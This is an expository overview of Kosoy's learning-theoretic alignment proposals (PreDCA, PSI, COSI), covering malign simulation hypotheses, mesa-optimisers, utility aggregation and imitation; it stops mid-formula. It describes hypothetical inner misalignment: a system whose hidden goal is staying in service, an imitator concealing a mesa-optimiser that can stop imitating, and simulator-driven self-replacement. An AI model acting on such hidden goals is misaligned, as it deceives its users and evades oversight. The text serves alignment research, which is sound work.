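A physicalist could still favor the simulation hypothesis if the simulators' universe were simpler than ours. If their laws of physics took 30 bits to specify instead of 45, the simulation would be 1,024 times as probable as the ordinary world. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the details of Solomonoff's prior contribute little to Christiano's conclusion, and that a more general argument about simulations can replace them. The early reply to Christiano had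 similarly argued that if an alien superintelligence has a strong incentive to simulate you, any rational agent in your position, human or artificial, should take seriously the possibility that it has. IBP therefore removes one large and artificial reason for believing in simulators, but a physicalist AI may have others.

Kosoy also told Filan that some Cartesian agents might arrive at physicalism by themselves. AIXI can't, because a physicalist hypothesis has to refer to the agent's own source code, and AIXI's is infinitely long. An agent with access to a computer might be able to run a short version of its own code and refer to that. This would reduce the problem, though she still expected some advantage from making the AI physicalist from the start.

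### Why an unwanted goal would look like a simulation

Outer alignment means giving an AI the right target, and inner alignment means that no unwanted goal arises inside the trained system. Suppose a company trains a system to answer customers' questions and rewards it for good ratings. Training might produce a system whose goal is to stay in service. It would answer helpfully as long as that kept it running, and its ratings would look the same as those of a system whose goal was to help. Researchers use the term mesa-optimiser for an agent that arises inside a learning system in this way.

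Kosoy argues that in PreDCA this problem reduces to the problem of malign simulations. Her argument concerns an AI that learns models of the world and uses them to calculate what to do, rather than one whose behaviour is trained directly. She suspects that the calculation can't create a mesa-optimiser because it involves only control, not learning. A chess program doesn't acquire a new goal by searching more moves ahead. If so, any mesa-optimiser must come from the learning. In this design, the AI learns by deciding which hypotheses to believe, so the mesa-optimiser must be inside a hypothesis.

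Her last step is to argue that any plausible physicalist hypothesis with a mesa-optimiser in it has to look like a malign simulation hypothesis. The true hypothesis contains agents, including Ruth, Omar and the cat, and their presence in it does no harm. An agent in a hypothesis can steer the AI only by controlling what the AI expects to happen. A physicalist hypothesis has no separate rule for the AI's observations that such an agent could exploit, so the agent would have to control the physical surroundings in which the AI's program runs. An agent with that much control is a simulator or something very like one.

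If the argument works, a single defence against simulators also solves inner alignment. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy writes that as far as she can tell PSI is the only protocol with an explanation of how it would achieve robust inner alignment, and that it doesn't limit the AI's abilities much.

The first step is open to doubt because modern systems may have no clear line between learning and control, as Kosoy acknowledged in a footnote to her 2022 outline. For example, a system that uses trial and error to find a good policy for a given hypothesis might learn a value function, which estimates how good each situation is. She proposed to count the value function as part of the hypothesis. That keeps the statement "every mesa-optimiser is inside a hypothesis" true, but it weakens the last step. A value function is a large collection of numbers and doesn't describe a universe, so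 the AI can't apply the bridge transform to it or look for simulators in it. The argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that plans by explicit calculation than for one that learns how to plan.

### Discarding hypotheses with a malign precursor

PreDCA's first defence relies on the precursor test. Simulators count as precursors because they could have left the simulation switched off. In Kosoy's 2022 outline, the AI discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or a previously created AI.

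Taken literally, this rule could discard the true hypothesis, because distant aliens can be precursors in the real universe too. The classifier therefore has to label these aliens irrelevant and the simulators malign. Since the two groups may be equally alien and intelligent, it would have to distinguish them by their actions. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building such a classifier.

She required only that most malign simulation hypotheses, weighted by probability, contain at least one precursor that the classifier labels malign. Whether this is enough depends on the starting odds. Suppose the filter removes 99.9 per cent of the weight of the simulation hypotheses in the table. For the Cartesian AI, the odds in favour of a simulation fall from about a million to one to about a thousand to one, so it is still convinced that it is in a simulation. For the physicalist AI, they fall from 1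 in 32 to 1 in 32,000. The filter is therefore useful only if something else, such as physicalism, has already removed most of the simulators' advantage.

Simulators who resemble the precursors that the AI should tolerate would be especially hard to catch. Suppose people a thousand years from now simulate Ruth's AI to take control of it. They are human, so the classifier labels them benign, and under the first outline the AI adds their utility functions to the combination it acts on. If they have an AI do this for them, the classifier may label that AI irrelevant, as it is meant to label earlier AIs.

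Kosoy doubted that the closeness test could replace the filter, because a cleverly arranged simulation might make a malign agent the user. A simulator is well placed to count as the user because it can read every character the AI prints and choose every pixel the AI sees, while Ruth's camera records only a little of what leaves her brain. The later rule, which discards hypotheses with more than one user, would help if the simulator and the simulated Ruth both passed the threshold, but not if the simulator replaced Ruth with something of its own.

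### Beliefs that the user would share

Kosoy then proposed a way to do without the filter, starting from Robert Aumann's agreement theorem. Under this theorem, two Bayesian reasoners with the same prior must assign the same probability to a claim if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Cartesian agents can still disagree because they only appear to share a prior. "My camera goes black" is a short description in each agent's language, but it refers to a different camera for each agent.

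Kosoy conjectured that physicalist agents do not have this excuse. In her 2022 version, two agents converge to compatible beliefs, however complicated the translation between their points of view, if:

1. they share the same physical universe;
2. cause and effect link them so tightly that each can see what the other sees;
3. neither has a privileged location in the universe;
4. they start from similar or compatible priors;
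5. they have similar utility functions, though she wasn't sure that this condition was necessary.

She gave two reasons for believing it. First, physicalist agents have no bridge rules, so differences between bridge rules can't lead them to assign different probabilities. Second, suppose Ruth and the AI watch each other closely, and a simulation is detailed enough to fool the AI indefinitely. The simulation must then include a detailed simulation of Ruth, because the AI would notice if she started behaving unlike herself. In IBP, Ruth exists in any simulation that runs her program. Ruth therefore has as much reason to think she is in the simulation as the AI has to think it is, even if the simulators aren't interested in her.

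If the conjecture is true, every hypothesis that the AI ends up taking seriously contains Ruth, whose causal loop with the AI identifies her as the user. Any potential mesa-optimiser would have to take the form of a hypothesis that Ruth should also believe and in which the AI still works for her. The AI would then not need to find and discard malign precursors, and nobody would have to build the classifier.

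An AI that acts for Ruth's sake, with exactly her values, can still cause a disaster for her if it doesn't share her beliefs. Suppose the AI has read her utility function correctly and is considering whether to replace itself with the simulators' program. This would be worth 100 to Ruth in the simulation and −1,000 in the real world. If Ruth's evidence supports a probability of 1 in 1,000 that they are in a simulation, the expected value given that evidence is about −999. If the AI puts the probability at 999 in 1,000, it expects about +99 and goes ahead.

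*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines an AI as aligned to the extent that it maximises the expected value of the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs. Kosoy calls the part about utility "axiological alignment" and the part about beliefs "epistemic alignment", and argues that epistemic alignment implies inner alignment. The AI can still know more than Ruth, because it starts from her beliefs and then gathers evidence she doesn't have.

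Agreement with Ruth only keeps the AI from being fooled where she, reasoning well from the same evidence, would not be. The more general argument about simulations doesn't depend on the AI's special position, so it applies equally to both of them. If good reasoning would convince them both that they were in a simulation, both would be wrong, and the AI might replace itself with Ruth's full approval. Kosoy's definition still counts that AI as aligned, which is defensible, since Ruth could not have chosen a better AI given what she believed.

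The argument about simulated users also has a gap, because simulators may need only a rough copy of Ruth, one that fools the AI but in which Ruth wouldn't recognise herself. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises this objection and offers two replies. The first is that the copy has to be good enough that the AI can't tell it from the real Ruth, and the second is that the designers could let the agent detector accept rough copies. The first reply is convincing for a simulation that has to fool the AI indefinitely. But the attack at three o'clock only has to work until three, and a copy that drinks coffee and types a few instructions might last that long. The second reply is risky because the less of Ruth a copy contains, the more freedom the simulators have to fill the rest with values that suit them.

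The fifth condition could undermine the whole argument. The AI is supposed to acquire Ruth's utility function by holding the right beliefs about who she is and what she wants. If agreement in beliefs requires similar utility functions, the theorem guarantees only that the AI will come to share Ruth's values if it comes to share them. Kosoy saw that this might make the conjecture "a useless tautology". She also saw a possible way out, based on a loose analogy with programs called FairBots in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. A FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, this seems circular, since each one's cooperation depends on the other's, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both find the proof and cooperate.

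The analogy shows that a circular condition can have a definite and favourable solution, but the agreement conjecture seems to have two stable outcomes. In one, the AI shares Ruth's values and beliefs. In the other, it mistakes a simulator for its user and shares neither, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A proof would have to rule out the second outcome, and Kosoy hasn't said how.

In her 2023 statement of the conjecture, Kosoy proposes that two IBP agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, should end up with similar posteriors, the beliefs they hold after taking that evidence into account. She drops the condition on utility functions without explaining why it is unnecessary. She adds in a footnote that IBP has no real rule for updating beliefs, and therefore no well-defined posterior in general, so the agents must agree in behaviour of some kind, and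 the conjecture has to be stated precisely before anyone can prove it.

It also applies only if Ruth is a physicalist agent, which Kosoy considers unclear, and only if her prior resembles the AI's. Kosoy expects the two priors to differ about as much as two versions of the Solomonoff prior written in different programming languages. If translating between the languages takes 30 bits, the AI and Ruth could start out disagreeing about the odds of some hypothesis by a factor of roughly a billion. Evidence eventually removes the disagreement if every mistake can be undone, but the disagreement matters if the AI faces an irreversible choice first. Kosoy thinks it may not matter critically, and that a later version of PSI might make more use of the prior it infers for the user.

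### Optimisers in the updating procedure

The discussion so far has left out the program that updates the AI's beliefs. Soto pointed out in 2022 that a mesa-optimiser could be in this program and not in any hypothesis. A program that simply tried every hypothesis in turn would be too simple to contain one, but no real AI could do that much computation. It would use complicated shortcuts to decide which hypotheses to consider and how to weigh them, and a hostile optimiser could exist partly or wholly in those shortcuts.

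Such an optimiser would not need a simulation. The AI will never model Ruth perfectly, so there will always be many slightly wrong models of her. Suppose two of them match on everything she has done so far, but differ on whether she would accept a large risk to humanity in return for some benefit. The optimiser could favour the wrong model and change nothing else. Every hypothesis would still have Ruth as its user, so the agreement conjecture might make this attack harder but wouldn't rule it out. Soto thought the wrong model was better understood as a failure of alignment than of competence, because something in the system could exploit it.

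Kosoy replied that the AI would run an algorithm mathematically proved, or at least conjectured, to converge to the correct hypothesis with high probability, rather than use ever more complicated shortcuts of this kind. She compared this with existing proofs about support vector machines, a standard classification method, and about reinforcement learning in small environments. She also hoped for an agreement theorem that would completely rule out undesirable hypotheses, but left its exact assumptions to future work. Soto said that this removed the main misunderstanding behind his worries. He had thought of PreDCA as an outer layer that designers could fit around any superintelligence, however it was built.

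The reply is sound as a description of what Kosoy intends to build. With it she also concedes that PreDCA offers no protection to someone who wraps it around a learning system that nobody understands. Her intended design depends almost entirely on theorems that haven't been proved yet. The proofs she cites cover small or simple classes of hypotheses, and the one about reinforcement learning assumes that the true environment is among the AI's hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism exists because an agent in the real world can't assume that. She would need a comparable result for hypotheses rich enough to describe a universe with people in it, and an algorithm fast enough to run.

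Even a theorem of that kind might not be enough by itself. Converging to the truth takes time, and an attack may need only one irreversible action early on. Also, no algorithm can use observations to choose between two hypotheses that predict the same observations, such as the real world and a perfect simulation of it, or two models of Ruth that differ only in situations that never arise. The choice then depends on the prior. Kosoy's answer to Soto therefore needs both the convergence theorem and the agreement theorem, and only the agreement theorem still lacks an exact statement.

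### Attacks on the AI's own machine

Kosoy separately treats "non-Cartesian" attacks, so named because they cross the supposed boundary between the AI's thinking and the world. Every program the AI runs on the envelope, the computer at its disposal, is also a physical process, and a few programs might harm the machine or escape from it. An AI that was certain calculations have no side effects might simulate a hostile agent out of curiosity and let it out.

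In 2022 Kosoy hoped that the malign-precursor filter would cover part of the problem. An attack that requires the AI to run something on the envelope would have to originate in a malign hypothesis, which the AI would already have discarded. In her reply to Soto, she assumed that the AI's core unit is too weak to mount an attack on its own, and proposed treating the rest of the problem as harmful side effects of running programs. The designers would give the AI a prior under which the vast majority of programs are harmless but some are not. If the prior is too pessimistic, the AI will avoid calculating anything, and if it is too optimistic, the AI will run something it shouldn't. Kosoy expects the range of workable priors between these extremes to widen as engineers make the machine more secure, so this part of the defence depends on ordinary computer security as well as mathematics.

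## From assisting the user to acting as an enhanced user

Suppose the AI has found the people it should serve in every hypothesis it still takes seriously, and has inferred a utility function for each of them. It has to combine these functions because it can follow only one policy. Kosoy called this step assistance, the "A" in PreDCA, and her 2022 outline covers it in a few sentences.

### Combining utility functions

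In that outline, the AI first merges the utility functions of all the human precursors within each hypothesis into a single function. It then puts the merged functions from different hypotheses on a common scale and combines them into an overall function. Kosoy did not specify how to do either step, writing only that the functions are "somehow normalized".

As in the cautious choice for Dana, the AI needs a common scale because rescaling one function before adding it to another can change the outcome. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that Ruth wants peace and quiet, and 0.4 to the hypothesis that she wants company. It can book her a week in a cabin or throw her a party.

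| | Ruth wants quiet (0.6) | Ruth wants company (0.4) | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with the company function doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Party | 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 |

Doubling the numbers doesn't change what either version of Ruth wants, but the AI now throws the party. The same thing can happen within a single hypothesis when the AI adds Ruth's utility function to Omar's.

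One remedy is to rescale every function so that its worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1, but then the extremes determine how much ordinary preferences count. Suppose the Ruth who wants company also dreads some remote outcome, which she rates at −990. Her scale now spans 1,000 points, so rescaling shrinks the difference between the party and the cabin to 0.01. The AI would book the cabin even if it assigned a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that she wants company.

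Kosoy also suggested letting the hypotheses vote. Each hypothesis ranks the possible policies by how well they serve its own users, and its vote is weighted by its prior probability. The AI then draws a policy at random from a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over policies. For any rival policy, the hypotheses that rank the drawn policy higher have, on average, at least as much total weight as those that rank the rival higher.

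The randomness matters when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a hypothesis with weight 0.40 ranks three policies A, B, C, another with weight 0.35 ranks them B, C, A, and a third with weight 0.25 ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.3.

A vote uses only rankings, so neither rescaling nor the size of the stakes affects it. With only two hypotheses there is no circle, and the one with more than half the weight always decides the result. If Ruth merely preferred the cabin under a hypothesis with a probability of 0.51, and the cabin would ruin her life under the other, the AI would still book the cabin.

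The AI can often avoid the conflict by finding out more. A policy specifies what to do after each observation, so "ask Ruth which she would like, then do that" may rank near the top under both hypotheses. Asking doesn't help when the AI already knows what the person would say but is unsure what it means. That was the difficulty with Dana, whose evening cigarettes fitted several goals. In such cases, the choice of scale or voting rule affects what the AI does.

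### Physicalist superimitation step by step

In 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* replaced assistance with superimitation, in which one agent (the imitator) receives the policy of another (the original) and pursues the same goals significantly better. Kosoy described physicalist superimitation (PSI) as an informal approach to designing a rigorous protocol, and as still fairly speculative. Elsewhere she has called it her current best guess about how to create an aligned AI, but said that the theory of agents has to come first.

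The simplest version works as follows:

1. For each hypothesis in the prior, the AI identifies all the agents.
2. It identifies the user among them, and discards the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
3. It infers that user's utility function.
4. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over the whole prior, counting in each hypothesis the utility of that hypothesis's user.

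The first step combines the bridge transform, which identifies the programs that are running, with a measure of agency. Kosoy now calls her measure the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). She interprets a policy's score as roughly the number of bits in its description that contribute to its agency. Several programs may fit the user equally well, and Kosoy expects the AI to choose between them by description length.

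These steps define only what the AI should maximise, and Kosoy hopes that some feasible algorithm will approximate the result.

The last step is an ordinary weighted sum, so it has the same problem as the cabin and the party, and the specification contains no rule for setting the scale. Kosoy thought a weighted sum probably isn't the best way to combine hypotheses for a different reason, that it does nothing to help acausal trade. This is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other but who each do their part because they expect the other to do the same. She therefore proposed two optional additions. The AI also infers each possible user's prior, meaning their beliefs before any evidence, and then carries out Nash bargaining between all the possible users. Nash bargaining chooses the policy that maximises the product of everyone's gains over a fallback policy, which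 here is the one the simplest version would choose.

Suppose the AI starts out unsure whether its user is Ruth, who cares most about forests, or Omar, who cares most about museums. The AI, Ruth and Omar all have priors that give each possibility a probability of one half. Whoever the user turns out to be, the AI can either work only for that person, which is worth 10 to the user and 0 to the other person, or compromise, which is worth 9 to the user and 6 to the other person.

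| Policy | Ruth's expected utility | Omar's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Work only for the actual user | 5 | 5 |
| Always compromise | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Compromise only if Omar is the user | 8 | 4.5 |

The simplest version counts only the actual user's utility, so the AI chooses 10 over 9 and never compromises. By their own priors, Ruth and Omar would each gain 2.5 if the AI always compromised, and the product of their gains would be 6.25. The last policy in the table would leave Omar worse off than the fallback, so bargaining excludes it.

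The bargain depends on the users' beliefs, so the AI has to infer their priors before it can bargain. If Ruth's prior had made her certain that she was the user, a compromise would have been worth 9 to her instead of 10, and she would have had no reason to accept it. Bargaining also removes part of the scale problem, because doubling Omar's utility function doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. But the fallback policy still comes from a weighted sum, so the choice of scale can influence the result where evidence can't separate the hypotheses.

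### What changed from PreDCA

PSI keeps most of PreDCA's machinery but drops several of the parts that Kosoy had been least able to define.

| | PreDCA, first outline (2022) | PSI (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding agents | Bridge transform and agency score | The same combination, under the name "agent detector" |
| Choosing among them | Precursor test, then a classifier | A tight causal loop with the AI |
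| Malign simulations | Discard hypotheses with a malign precursor | No filter; the agreement conjecture has to do this work |
| Whose values count | All human precursors | One user per hypothesis |
| Combining hypotheses | Normalised utility functions or a maximal lottery | Expected utility, with optional Nash bargaining |
| The user's beliefs | Not used | Optional, for the bargaining |

In PSI, the precursor test is no longer a separate step. Kosoy kept the test in 2022 to prevent the AI from creating a new agent and making that agent its user. PSI seems to prevent this with a different rule. The AI models only the part of the user's life before the AI began to affect them, and an agent the AI created has no such part.

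In the simplest version, the AI adopts only the user's utility function and uses its own prior. In the extended version, it also adopts the user's prior. It has no reason to adopt the user's habits or usual ways of solving problems, except where these are useful or the user values them for their own sake.

Kosoy left open what kind of agent the user is. If people are physicalist agents, the AI can adopt their values directly, since both have values about computations. As of 2023, this option required either explaining why the monotonicity requirement suits human values on reflection or changing IBP to remove it. If people are Cartesian agents, whose values concern their own actions and observations, the AI could be what Kosoy calls a transcartesian agent, which privileges the user instead of itself in its hypotheses. She had only a sketch of how to formalise this. Alternatively, the AI could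 remain a physicalist and translate the user's values into values about computations, but the monotonicity requirement would then make it ignore any wish for a computation not to run.

She thought this defect might not matter much, because the AI would have no strong incentive to run the unwanted computations itself. That is somewhat reassuring about simulated suffering inside the AI, but it doesn't help Dana, who already has a craving and wants the AI to stop it. In a later review of her status report, Kosoy called monotonicity by far the biggest issue with IBP, and therefore with PSI. Ogren's conservative bridge transform, if it holds up, makes it much easier to treat people as physicalists.

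### Where the extra ability comes from

Research on inferring goals from behaviour usually aims for a machine that does as well as the person, or does better only by being less erratic. Superimitation requires a greater improvement. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that the AI can presumably infer the original's utility function exactly only in the limit where the original's agency score goes to infinity. In that limit, the original already acts optimally, so the AI has nothing to improve. A real person has a finite score, so the AI's version of their utility function will be slightly wrong, and the harm from that error may outweigh the benefit of better planning.

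Suppose Ruth manages her own affairs and scores 60 out of 100 by her standards. An AI with her exact utility function might score 90. An AI that had overlooked how much she values her privacy might score 95 by its mistaken standard but only 40 by hers.

Kosoy concluded that the theory needs a mechanism that gives the imitator a definite advantage over the original, most obviously better senses and more ways to act. She considered two versions. In one, each of the AI's observations and actions corresponds to one of Ruth's. For instance, many detailed images might all count as "sees the garden". The AI then scores its own history as if it were Ruth's, so it would wrongly count going through the motions of Ruth enjoying herself as Ruth enjoying herself.

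In the other version, Ruth and the AI act side by side. This resembles cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine helps a person whose goal it has to discover. Here, though, the AI knows Ruth's whole policy from the start. It sees everything she sees and does, and maximises her utility function. If that function depends only on her observations, the AI can maximise it by surrounding her with pleasant illusions. It is also unclear how to build a machine that observes everything a person does. The illusions and the play-acting both come from defining values over observations, and Kosoy hopes that a better account of what values are about will remove them.

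Even with those problems solved, Kosoy found better senses and actions a disappointing source of advantage, because an AI with no other advantage might be unable to compete with other AIs. She preferred to give the imitator more computing power. She modeled this with the metacognitive agent, which can run programs through an internal interface, as an IBP agent does on its envelope. The imitator might run the same programs as the original faster, or run programs the original couldn't run at all. She expected the mathematical comparison to be between two agents that could both run every program in the long run but approach that limit at different speeds.

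She also suspects that a metacognitive version of ADAM would interpret part of a person's inner life as use of this interface, such as Ruth working out in her head whether she can afford a holiday. The AI could then pursue Ruth's goals with far more calculation than she could do herself.

This fits Kosoy's view of why people make mistakes. She is unconvinced by experiments that supposedly show people have no utility function, partly because she suspects many of them don't replicate and partly because, as she had told Christiano, people recognise their own biases as mistakes. She attributes irrationality to some combination of limited computing or information, errors that vanish in the limit the theory describes, and noise that isn't part of the person's reasoning. If she is right, an enhanced version of Ruth would avoid many of Ruth's mistakes and keep her values.

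Kosoy has a more general reply to people who doubt that humans have values definite enough for this. Anyone who asks whether an AI is aligned or safe is already using a model in which people have more or less definite values. The model may be inexact, but so is the idea of the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use even though nobody can say precisely which particles belong to the sun. If a person turns out to consist of several agents, or to want different things at different times, she expects either to extend the theory or to find that the parts cooperate closely enough to count as one agent. This is a good reason to start with the simple model, but it doesn't help the AI choose between the candidate goals for Dana, which are all equally definite.

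### How far imitation can go

A plain imitator predicts what a person would do and does that, so it does not need a utility function. A faithful copy of a decent person should be about as safe as that person, but it also makes the same mistakes and has the same limits.

It isn't obvious that a machine can learn to make such a copy. Proofs that a learner converges to the truth usually assume realizability, meaning that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Kosoy suggested in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* that, with enough computing power, a human mind might meet this condition long before the rest of the world does. An algorithm that works only in realizable settings could then copy a person, and the copied reasoning would cope with a world that the algorithm could not have learned to handle.

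Kosoy called the likely result an imitation plateau. AI would reach roughly human level and take over a lot of work, then stay at that level until someone discovered the missing ingredients of general intelligence. Developers could still improve on the human by running the copy faster, removing some of the noise, or simulating the person on a good day. She wrote this when GPT-3 was current. Developers have since combined imitation with reinforcement learning, so the abilities of today's systems are little evidence about how far imitation alone can go.

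A shortage of data could also limit an imitator. There are far more records of average people than of excellent researchers, so Kosoy thought a copy of an average person might come first. Long stretches of thought are harder to copy than short ones, because a record of someone's behaviour reflects the events around them as well as how their mind works, and the learner has to average those events out over many separate episodes. A thousand hours of recordings contain 1,000 one-hour episodes but only ten 100-hour episodes, and research may well require the longer ones.

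One reader thought that imitators could soon get past the plateau by writing out their reasoning in full and training their successors on the transcripts. Kosoy replied that a learner copying a transcript can't tell which features serve the goal and which don't, such as the choice between two ways of phrasing the same thought. It therefore has to reproduce all of them, which may be much harder than achieving the goal. Superimitation avoids this difficulty because the AI can pursue the goal without reproducing the phrasing.

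In another exchange, Kosoy argued that larger imitators might become dangerous, though she said her ideas had partly taken shape that day. She assumed that the learner behaves roughly like a Bayesian reasoner with limited computing power and a preference for simple hypotheses, which she thought true of transformers, the networks behind modern language models. As networks grow, their hypotheses may come to include a faithful model of a brain. But a brain takes a very long description, so this hypothesis starts with a tiny probability.

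Suppose a faithful model of the person takes a million bits to describe. A competing hypothesis describes an agent that reasons better than the learner. This agent infers much of how a human brain must work from what it knows about evolution and the person's surroundings, and it imitates the person to serve its own ends. If describing the agent takes only 50,000 bits, the learner initially gives this hypothesis 2^950,000 times the probability of the faithful model. As long as both make the same predictions, the data won't change that ratio. The learner has then acquired a mesa-optimiser that can stop imitating the person whenever it chooses.

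Before Kosoy joined the exchange, another participant pointed out that existing language models seemed able to plan because they copied human planning, and that there was little sign of them copying humans as part of a plan of their own. This participant took each stronger model of the same kind as weak evidence that the switch to the second pattern would come later than otherwise expected. Kosoy found it very plausible that the models of the time had not made this switch, but she expected it to happen before AI could do any task requiring reasoning as sophisticated as inferring facts about human brains from an understanding of the wider world. She admitted that she couldn't turn this into a concrete milestone, so developers get no clear warning sign from her argument.

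One objection to Kosoy's argument was that such an agent might be simple to describe but slow to run, and a network with limited computing power can't contain very slow programs. She answered that the agent probably wouldn't add much to the enormous amount of computation already needed to emulate a brain.

The danger she sees in imitators helps to explain why she wants a physicalist AI. The AI in PSI is itself supposed to use evolution and the rest of the world as evidence about the human brain, so a smarter agent inside one of its hypotheses should have less of an advantage. The AI may also need to know less about the user than an imitator does. If any of a thousand slightly different programs could be Ruth's, and they all yield the same utility function, the AI doesn't have to find out which one is hers.

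### A choice of treatment

Suppose Ruth has a heart condition and wants as many healthy years as possible. Three treatments are available, including a new drug she has never heard of.

| Treatment | Healthy years | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 12 for certain | 12 |
| Operation | 20 with a probability of 0.9, otherwise none | 18 |
| New drug | 19 if it has no hidden harm, 4 if it has | Depends on the probability of hidden harm |

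Ruth reads in a leaflet that 10 in every 100 patients die in the operation. This frightens her, and she chooses the tablets. If she had read instead that 90 in every 100 survive, she would have chosen the operation.

An AI that accurately imitates Ruth also chooses the tablets, but faster. An AI that imitates her as she would be on a calmer day might choose the operation. Neither AI would choose the drug unless Ruth would have looked for other treatments.

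An AI built on PreDCA's first outline infers that Ruth wants healthy years and compares all three treatments using its own beliefs. If it gives hidden harm a 5 per cent probability, the drug is worth 18.25 years. But Omar is also a human precursor, and he wants Ruth back at her desk next week, which only the tablets would allow. If he rates the tablets at 20 and the other treatments at 10, and the AI simply adds the two utility functions, the tablets total 32, the drug 28.25 and the operation 28, so Ruth gets the tablets because of Omar's preference.

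The simplest version of PSI has only one user, so Omar's convenience counts only as much as Ruth cares about it, and the AI chooses the drug. The rest of the calculation is the same as in PreDCA. Assisting one person and acting as an enhanced version of that person both mean maximising the utility function the AI has inferred for them, so the change here is smaller than the new name suggests.

Adding Ruth's prior does make a difference. Suppose she is wary of new drugs and gives hidden harm a probability of 30 per cent, which makes the drug worth only 14.5 years. If every hypothesis the AI still considers contains the same Ruth, the possible users all want the same thing, and bargaining amounts to choosing the policy that is best according to her prior. Without further evidence, this AI chooses the operation. But it also has time to read a long trial of the drug that Ruth would never have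 read herself. If the trial's results are ten times as likely without hidden harm as with it, her 30 per cent falls to about 4 per cent, the drug is worth about 18.4 years, and the AI chooses the drug.

| Design | What the AI uses | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Ruth's behaviour | Tablets |
| PreDCA, first outline | Ruth's and Omar's values, the AI's beliefs | Tablets |
| PSI, simplest version | Ruth's values, the AI's beliefs | New drug |
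| PSI with the user's prior | Ruth's values and prior | Operation, or the new drug after reading the trial |

The example assumes that the AI has correctly inferred Ruth's wish for healthy years. But her reaction to the leaflet is systematic, like Dana's smoking, so the AI could infer that it is part of what she wants. If she would choose the operation whenever she had read both leaflets, her choice of the tablets looks like a result of limited information. However, everything she does would also fit a goal that includes avoiding operations after reading only a frightening leaflet. PSI needs an account of limited reasoning that rules out such goals, and so far Kosoy has only a research direction.

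Choosing a treatment is also separate from getting Ruth to take it. Kosoy sees the AI's ability to pursue goals in the world directly as an advantage of PSI. The AI's plans don't have to be based on a prediction of what Ruth would do, she doesn't have to understand them, and the design sets no limit on the AI's methods. The AI will show Ruth the trial and leave the choice to her if it recognizes that she values deciding for herself. Nothing else in the specification requires it to ask her.

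### Computational superimitation

In 2026 Kosoy wrote that she hopes to build a superintelligent AI based on COSI "or some evolution of COSI", on conditions that include a much more developed theory. She was replying to *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, which describes COSI's assumptions as ones that very few people understand well enough to question. The essay also calls them totally different, meaning different from the assumptions of other alignment approaches, not from those of PSI.

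As of October 2026, neither Kosoy nor Appel nor CORAL appears to have published a specification of COSI, so there is no way to tell which of PSI's steps it keeps. In CORAL's undated funding request, Kosoy sets out the group's plans and mentions only PSI. Kosoy lists three areas of current work: how learners can exploit the fact that the world is made up of parts, metacognitive agents, and how several agents can learn about one another. Metacognitive agents are the intended source of the imitator's extra computing power, and a theory of several agents might support the bargaining step, but the request doesn't connect either with COSI.

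The name is a little evidence about the design. "Superimitation" suggests that the AI still infers its user's goals and pursues them better than the user could. Replacing "physicalist" with "computational" might mean that the AI no longer has to be an IBP agent, as in the transcartesian design. The change might equally be a clearer label for the same idea, since values in IBP already concern computations.

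## What has been proved, and what a working system would still need

Kosoy and her colleagues have proved theorems about the bridge transform and about infra-Bayesian learners in much simpler settings. Nobody has proved that an AI built to the specification of PSI or COSI would find its user, infer that person's values or serve them well. COSI is not necessarily a new design. Kosoy renamed IBP "formal computational realism" to bring it closer to philosophers' terms, and she changed the protocol's name to match.

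### Theorems about the bridge transform

The theorems in Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* show that the bridge transform behaves consistently, for instance when an AI moves to a more detailed description of the world. One of them, proved in an appendix (Kosoy 2021), concerns an AI that tracks only some programs, as any real AI would have to. A transform that leaves some programs out allows every belief about the remaining programs that the full transform allows, and perhaps more. Such an AI can therefore fail to recognize that a program must be running, but it can't wrongly conclude that one must be.

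The robot turns left when P and Q return the same output and right when they differ. If the AI tracks both programs, it can hold Q's output fixed, see that changing P's output changes the turn, and infer that P runs. If it doesn't track Q, either output of P is compatible with either turn, so it has no reason to think that P runs. In the same way, an AI that tracks too few programs might overlook Ruth, but this omission alone wouldn't make it detect a person who isn't there.

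The original proofs assume a finite set of programs, while the protocol has to search an infinite one. In January 2023 Kosoy wrote that the obvious extension to infinite sets has problems. She proposed a stricter structure for translating one set of programs into another, in which each output in the new set depends on only finitely many outputs in the old one, and each old output affects only finitely many new ones. In her notes, she defines this structure but doesn't re-prove the finite theorems for it.

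Gergely Szűcs has since used IBP to interpret quantum mechanics, which suggests that the framework can express a serious physical theory. For most of the year after publishing *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy worked instead on how well infra-Bayesian agents learn from repeated choices.

### Theorems about simpler learners

The infra-Bayesian agent that chose a safe 4 over a gamble already knew that the probability of a 1 was between 0.2 and 0.8. A learner has to discover such limits. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that acts over many rounds. In each round, the agent takes an action, observes something, and calculates its reward with a formula it knows from the start. Each of its models gives a set of probability distributions for every action. Nature can pick any distribution in the set, and can change its pick each round in response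 to what the agent has done.

An agent's regret is the total reward it could have guaranteed itself by knowing a true model from the start, minus the total reward it gets. If the model guarantees a reward of 0.7 per round, an agent that averages 0.7 has no regret, even if the best action always gives 0.8. The agent learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

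One of their results covers tasks divided into episodes that all start from the same state. For episodes of H steps, with S possible states and A actions, they prove that some algorithm keeps the regret over T episodes to roughly

H √(S³AT)

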